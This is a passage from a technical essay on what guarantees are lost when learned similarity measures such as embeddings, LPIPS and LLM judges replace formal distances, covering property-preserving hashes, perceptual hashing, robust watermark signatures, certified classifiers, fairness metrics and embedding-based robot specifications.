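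A judge's answers can change with details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the items. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng and colleagues asked language models which of two answers to a question was better. When the researchers swapped the order of two answers of similar quality, GPT-4's verdict stayed the same only 65% of the time. The study tested judgments of quality rather than similarity, and GPT-4 is now an old model, but an engineer can check any judge the same way, by asking about each pair in both orders. Averaging the two scores removes the effect of order, but it doubles the computation and doesn't remove errors the judge makes in both orders, such as overlooking that one report gives a dose of 5 mg and the other 50 mg.

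## What guarantees are lost when a learned distance replaces a defined one?

When engineers test an embedding model or a language-model judge, they learn only about the pairs they try. With a formula such as L1 distance, we can prove statements about every pair of pictures, including pairs nobody has seen and pairs an attacker chooses. Property-preserving hashing, a tool from cryptography, depends on such proofs.

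### Hashes that answer a question

A hash function h turns a file into a string of bits called a digest. With an ordinary cryptographic hash, changing one bit of the file gives a completely different digest, so a program can use digests to find exact copies but not near copies. Elette Boyle, Rio LaVigne and Vinod Vaikuntanathan proposed hashes that preserve the answer to a chosen yes-or-no question P about two files, such as "Is the distance between x and y at most t?" A second program, eval, gets only the two digests and should give the same answer:

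eval(h(x), h(y)) = P(x, y).

The user draws h at random from a large family of functions. For every pair x and y, the probability that the two sides differ must be negligible, which in cryptography means that it eventually falls below 1/λ, 1/λ² and every higher power of 1/λ as the security parameter λ grows. An error probability of 2^(−λ), which is about 3 in 10³⁹ at λ = 128, is negligible, but a fixed 1% is not.

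A robust hash meets a stricter condition. Any efficient attacker who sees h and then looks for a pair that makes eval give the wrong answer must fail, except with negligible probability. Cryptographers can prove this for L1 or Hamming distance because P is a formula. They could not start a proof if P were "x and y show the same bridge", because that property has no mathematical definition.

### A hash for L1 distance

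Asghar and colleagues built the first property-preserving hash for a test based on L1 distance. They had in mind a cloud service that checks uploads against a list of banned pictures without seeing the uploads themselves. Their hash works as follows:

1. Choose a prime p larger than the number n of pixel values, and give each position i a different random label aᵢ between 1 and p − 1.
2. Turn the picture x into the polynomial σₓ(z) = (1 − a₁z)^(x₁) · … · (1 − aₙz)^(xₙ), with all arithmetic modulo p.
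3. Store the coefficients up to z^t as the digest.

To compare two pictures, the program divides one polynomial by the other, so everything the pictures share cancels. Suppose x is (2, 1, 0, 4) and y is (3, 0, 1, 4). Then

σ_y / σₓ = (1 − a₁z)(1 − a₃z) / (1 − a₂z).

The top has degree 2 because two values went up by one step each, and the bottom has degree 1 because one value went down by one step. The digests contain only the first coefficients, but a version of Euclid's algorithm for finding common divisors can recover both degrees from those coefficients if the pictures are close enough.

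The program reports a match whenever the total increase is below t/2 and the total decrease is at most t/2 − 3. This holds for every pair of pictures and every choice of labels, so an attacker can't avoid a match while staying within these limits. The guarantee against the opposite error, a match between distant pictures, is weaker. Asghar and colleagues estimate the probability of this error at about 1/p³, or less than 2^(−51) for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Simulations support the estimate, but it is unproven, and an attacker who knows the labels might be able to find such a pair.

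The digest has about t · log₂ n bits, so it is short only for small thresholds:

| Picture | Threshold t | Picture, in bits | Digest, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, 28 by 28 | 78 | 6,272 | 749 |
| Greyscale, 28 by 28 | 2,007 | 6,272 | about 19,300 |
| Colour, 224 by 224 | 15,052 | 1,204,224 | 258,889 |
| Colour, 224 by 224, in 1,000 blocks | 384 per block | 1,204,224 | about 2,800,000 |

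Asghar and colleagues timed the method at the larger thresholds, where the digest is longer than the picture. On an Apple M3 processor, comparing two small greyscale pictures took 0.08 seconds. For large colour pictures, they split each picture into 1,000 blocks and compared the blocks separately, which took about 13 seconds per pair of pictures. At that speed, checking one upload against a million pictures would take about 150 days, though many processors could share the work. Splitting also weakens the guarantee. If every block has to match, a small logo in one corner can prevent a match even when the whole picture is well within the threshold.

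### Pictures that fall outside the guarantee

The proof covers changes in pixel values, so it helps catch altered copies only if copies that look alike also have similar pixel values. Asghar and colleagues altered 1,000 photographs and measured the average effect in two ways. The first was LPIPS, the learned distance for image patches, where they treat values below 0.2 as similar and values above 0.3 as clearly different. The second was the total increase or total decrease in pixel values, whichever was larger, as a percentage of the largest possible change. This percentage has to stay below 0.5 at the threshold used for the timings.

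| Alteration | LPIPS | Larger one-way change | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint attack noise | 0.05 | 0.23% | yes |
| Stronger attack noise | 0.25 | 0.56% | no |
| Contrast reduced by a quarter | 0.02 | 0.57% | no |
| Brightness reduced by a quarter | 0.02 | 2.31% | no |

By LPIPS, the dimmed photographs are closer to the originals than the ones with faint noise are, but they exceed the limit more than four times over. Dimming does especially badly because all the changes go in the same direction. With t = 1,000, the test accepts a picture in which some values rise by a total of 300 and others fall by a total of 300, but rejects one in which values fall by a total of 600, although both have an L1 distance of 600. Shifting a picture can do even worse, as the striped rows in the first section showed.

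A higher threshold would accept the dimmed photographs, but also more unrelated ones. In a collection of 9,459 photographs, no two different ones matched at thresholds up to 0.8% of the largest possible distance. Accepting the dimmed photographs requires a threshold of about 4.6%, at which fewer than 2% of different pairs match. But at a rate of 2%, each new upload would match about 190 of the 9,459 photographs.

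Asghar and colleagues justify L1 partly by its link to L2 distance, but the bounds in the first section that link the two are loose for large pictures. The L1 threshold must be about 3,880 to catch every colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels within L2 distance 10 of another. That threshold also accepts a picture in which fifteen values change from 0 to 255, which is an L2 distance of 988.

### Perceptual hashing

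Companies that look for copies of banned pictures mostly use perceptual hashes, which are designed to give similar digests to pictures that look alike. McKeown and Buchanan (2022) describe the usual steps in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*. A program extracts broad features of a picture, such as its large areas of light and dark, and turns them into a digest with a fixed number of bits. A second program counts the bits that differ between two digests. Dimming a picture by a quarter leaves the lighter areas lighter than the rest, so most of the bits can stay the same. Facebook's PDQ produces 256 bits by a hand-written method, and Apple's NeuralHash produces 96 bits with a trained network.

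Ideally, the digests of two unrelated pictures differ in about half their bits, as they would by chance. McKeown and Buchanan compared each of about a million photographs with 50 others chosen at random. Most methods came close to a half on average, but some gave many photographs the same digest. One method based on colours had three groups of more than 20,000 photographs with identical digests, and Wavehash had one group of 5,527. PDQ kept unrelated photographs well apart. Its 256-bit length helps, because the share of bits that differ by chance has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points for 256 bits and about 6 for 64.

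No theorem guarantees that pictures which look alike will match, because there is no formula for looking alike. Even with a formula, matching pictures by whether their digests are equal would produce errors too often. Suppose two pictures should get the same digest whenever their L1 distance is at most a hundredth of the maximum. We can then turn an all-black picture into an all-white one in 100 steps, none of which should change the digest. If black and white get different digests at least half the time, some step must change the digest at least 0.5% of the time, which is far from negligible. A property-preserving hash avoids this problem because its comparison function, eval, does more than check whether the digests are equal.

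Attackers can exploit the errors of perceptual hashes. McKeown and Buchanan cite studies in which the hashes of altered copies were so far from those of the originals that a threshold loose enough to catch them would have matched too many unrelated pictures. Other researchers found different pictures with the same NeuralHash digest.

### Signatures on text

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a document, and that anyone can check. Changing one bit of the document normally makes the check fail. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) constructs signatures that tolerate small changes by signing a property-preserving hash of the text instead of the text itself. The check succeeds only if the signature on the hash is genuine and the hash's eval function finds the new text close to the signed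 one. The paper uses these signatures in a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies text from a particular language model. The model generates text in blocks and hides the signature of each block in the next.

Lin and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient attacker can make the check accept text that is far from everything the model wrote. They measure distance by the number of bits that differ, known as Hamming distance. In ASCII, "t" and "w" differ in two bits, so a signature on "The drug is not safe" that tolerates two wrong bits is also valid for "The drug is now safe". Adding a space at the start keeps the meaning but shifts every later character, which can make the check fail. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that Hamming distance may miss many ways of removing a watermark, and they doubt that any single test of closeness could settle every question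 of authorship. Their scheme can therefore recover the original text from an altered copy, so a person can compare the two.

Fairoze and colleagues tried a similar scheme for images in 2025, using an embedding model. They proved that any image that passes the check has an embedding close to that of a genuine watermarked image. But they then found it easy to produce images that look different and have close embeddings. Lin and colleagues call the resulting guarantee "vacuous", because an attacker can satisfy it with an image that looks nothing like the original. A property-preserving hash would rule out this attack, but the ones available for images compare pixels or their bits.

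### Certificates for classifiers

Some classifiers come with a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that the classifier gives the same label to every picture within distance ε of a given picture x. When the distance is a p-norm, these pictures form a norm ball. A certificate is useful only if every picture in the ball should have the same label.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this on handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They used a classifier certified to label at least 87% of the test digits correctly even if an attacker changes every pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then altered digits within this limit so that people would read them as different digits. A program made 100 of these images, and one of the researchers made 50 by hand. Forty people labelled the altered images.

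| Pictures | At least 70% of people agreed on a new digit | Classifier agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Made by a program | 37% | 63% |
| Made by hand | 88% | 12% |

The classifier gave 96% of the program's pictures their original labels, as we would expect from the certificate. The proof is correct, but it requires the classifier to keep the original label even when an alteration within the limit actually changes the digit, and the label is then wrong. An undefended classifier agreed with people on 51% of the program's successful alterations, while one designed to resist such changes agreed on only 8%.

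A smaller ball would exclude these pictures, but like the stricter thresholds in the first section, it would also exclude harmless changes such as a slight rotation. Tramèr and colleagues tested only digits because classifiers for more complex pictures did not yet resist large changes. But the same problem arises with any distance that puts some picture with a different label closer to the original than one with the same label.

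They also prove that building a distance without this defect is as hard as building a perfect classifier. If every picture is closer to all pictures with its own label than to any picture with a different label, one labelled example of each digit is enough to classify everything, since the nearest example always has the right label. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives a suitable distance, which is 0 between pictures with the same label and 1 between pictures with different labels.

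Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the norm ball with the set of pictures within a given LPIPS distance and trained classifiers on altered pictures from that set. They tested the classifiers on photographs in 100 classes with five kinds of alteration, including noise, distortion and recolouring. Their classifier, which had not trained on any of the five, correctly classified 32.5% of photographs under all five, compared with 12.3% for one trained with an L2 limit and 0.5% for one trained with an L∞ limit. But these figures cover only the attacks they tried. A stronger attack, which also used LPIPS to limit its changes, reduced the accuracy of the most robust classifier they studied to 2.4%.

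### Misleading a learned distance

LPIPS is a neural network, so an attacker can mislead it as well. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, took 12,227 forced-choice tests in which everyone had picked the same picture as closer to the reference. They altered that picture in ways people don't notice, to make a similarity measure score the other one as closer. They succeeded against every measure they studied, including hand-written ones, though not on every picture.

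Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, found that changing pixels by at most 5% of their range could raise the LPIPS distance above 0.5 for nearly all the photographs they tried. Earlier results suggested that people can see the difference between two pictures at that distance. Ghazanfari and colleagues trained a new version, R-LPIPS, on pictures that included such changes, and compared how well both versions agreed with people in forced-choice tests:

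| Alterations in the test | LPIPS | LPIPS under attack | R-LPIPS | R-LPIPS under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial alterations | 74.6% | 63.5% | 70.9% | 63.9% |
| Distortions made by neural networks | 83.5% | 68.9% | 83.0% | 73.7% |
| Extra video frames | 63.0% | 51.5% | 63.3% | 59.0% |

Under attack, R-LPIPS did much better than the original version on video frames but hardly better on artificial alterations, where it was also less accurate without an attack. These results don't rule out that a stronger attack could fool R-LPIPS.

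For a proof, engineers can limit how fast the embedding changes. They build the network f so that, for some number L and all pictures x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. Together with the triangle inequality, it means an edit of size e can change the learned distance to any other picture by at most L · e. Suppose L is 1, two pictures match if their learned distance is at most 0.5, and a copy is at learned distance 0.2 from the original. Then an attacker who edits the copy by less than 0.3 can't break the match.

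The condition limits how far apart f can put two pictures, but not how close together. A network that gives every picture the same vector satisfies it, so every picture matches every other. To keep different pictures apart, we would need a second inequality that sets a minimum distance between the embeddings of pictures that differ in meaning. But then we would have to define when two pictures differ in meaning. If we used pixel distance instead, f would have to separate the bridge in sunshine from the bridge in fog.

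A small Lipschitz constant L can also keep the embeddings of two pictures close together when they should be far apart. Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, which is an L2 distance of at most √20, or about 4.5. If L is 0.1, the embeddings of the 3 and the 5 can be at most about 0.45 apart, however the network is trained.

### Treating similar people similarly

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues used the same kind of inequality in 2012 to define individual fairness, the idea that a decision system should treat similar people similarly. If M(x) is the system's set of probabilities for each outcome for person x, they require

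D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

for every two people. D measures the difference between the probabilities, and d measures how different the people are for the purpose of the decision. If two loan applicants are at distance 0.1 and one has a 70% chance of approval, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%.

An engineer can prove that a system satisfies this rule once somebody supplies d. Dwork and colleagues assumed that d was given, and suggested that a regulator or civil rights organisation might propose it and that it should be open to public debate. The proof doesn't show that d is fair. If d puts a large distance between people from different neighbourhoods, the system can treat them very differently and still satisfy the rule. If d is learned from past decisions, it could reproduce old prejudices. Choosing d also means choosing which respects matter, and Goodman's argument implies that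 this can't be decided by logic. As with embeddings, a system that gives everyone the same chance of a loan satisfies the rule for any d.

### Requirements written with embeddings

Engineers who want to prove that a robot behaves safely first have to write down what it must do. This is easy for "stay at least one metre from the wall" if the robot knows its position, but hard for "avoid fire" if it has only a camera. Kapoor, Hammer and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrained Embeddings as a Behavior Specification Mechanism*, propose writing such requirements as distances between embeddings. The user supplies example pictures of a goal and of a danger, and a model turns them into vectors g and a. If z is the embedding of what the camera currently sees, a simple requirement has two parts:

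- at some point, dist(z, g) ≤ ε₁, so the robot reaches the goal;
- at every point, dist(z, a) > ε₂, so the robot stays away from the danger.

A program can also score how well a planned route meets a requirement. Suppose ε₁ minus the distance to the goal is −0.046, −0.053, 0.083 and 0.054 at four successive moments. The score for reaching the goal is the highest of these, 0.083, and the plan succeeds because the score is positive. In simulated tests, a robot that planned routes this way had to visit two rooms in order. It succeeded with L2 distance, though with a score of only 0.0001, and failed to reach the second room with L1 distance or cosine similarity.

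Suppose someone proves that a robot's camera embedding will always stay more than ε₂ from the fire vector. The proof covers every camera picture the robot can receive under the stated assumptions, but it doesn't rule out a fire whose embedding is farther away than ε₂, perhaps because smoke hides the flames. For the goal, the danger is that a picture of the wrong room could fall within ε₁ of the goal vector, and the robot would count as having arrived. If the proof relies on a second model to predict the next camera picture, that model's errors can also make it wrong.

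Only tests can show how often fires fall within ε₂. If 3,000 randomly drawn pictures of fires all fall within it, we can be 95% confident that the model misses fewer than 0.1% of fires drawn in the same way. The calculation doesn't apply to kinds of fire missing from the collection the pictures were drawn from, or to pictures that someone has chosen to mislead the model. A robust property-preserving hash, by contrast, has to work even when an attacker chooses the inputs.

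Kapoor and colleagues regard the choice of thresholds as an open problem. A distance of one metre has a clear physical meaning, but they ask what a distance of 0.1 between two embeddings means, and how the two pictures are similar. They suggest adjusting the distances to match known physical distances or people's judgements. This would make the thresholds easier to interpret, but the adjusted distances would still need testing on new scenes.
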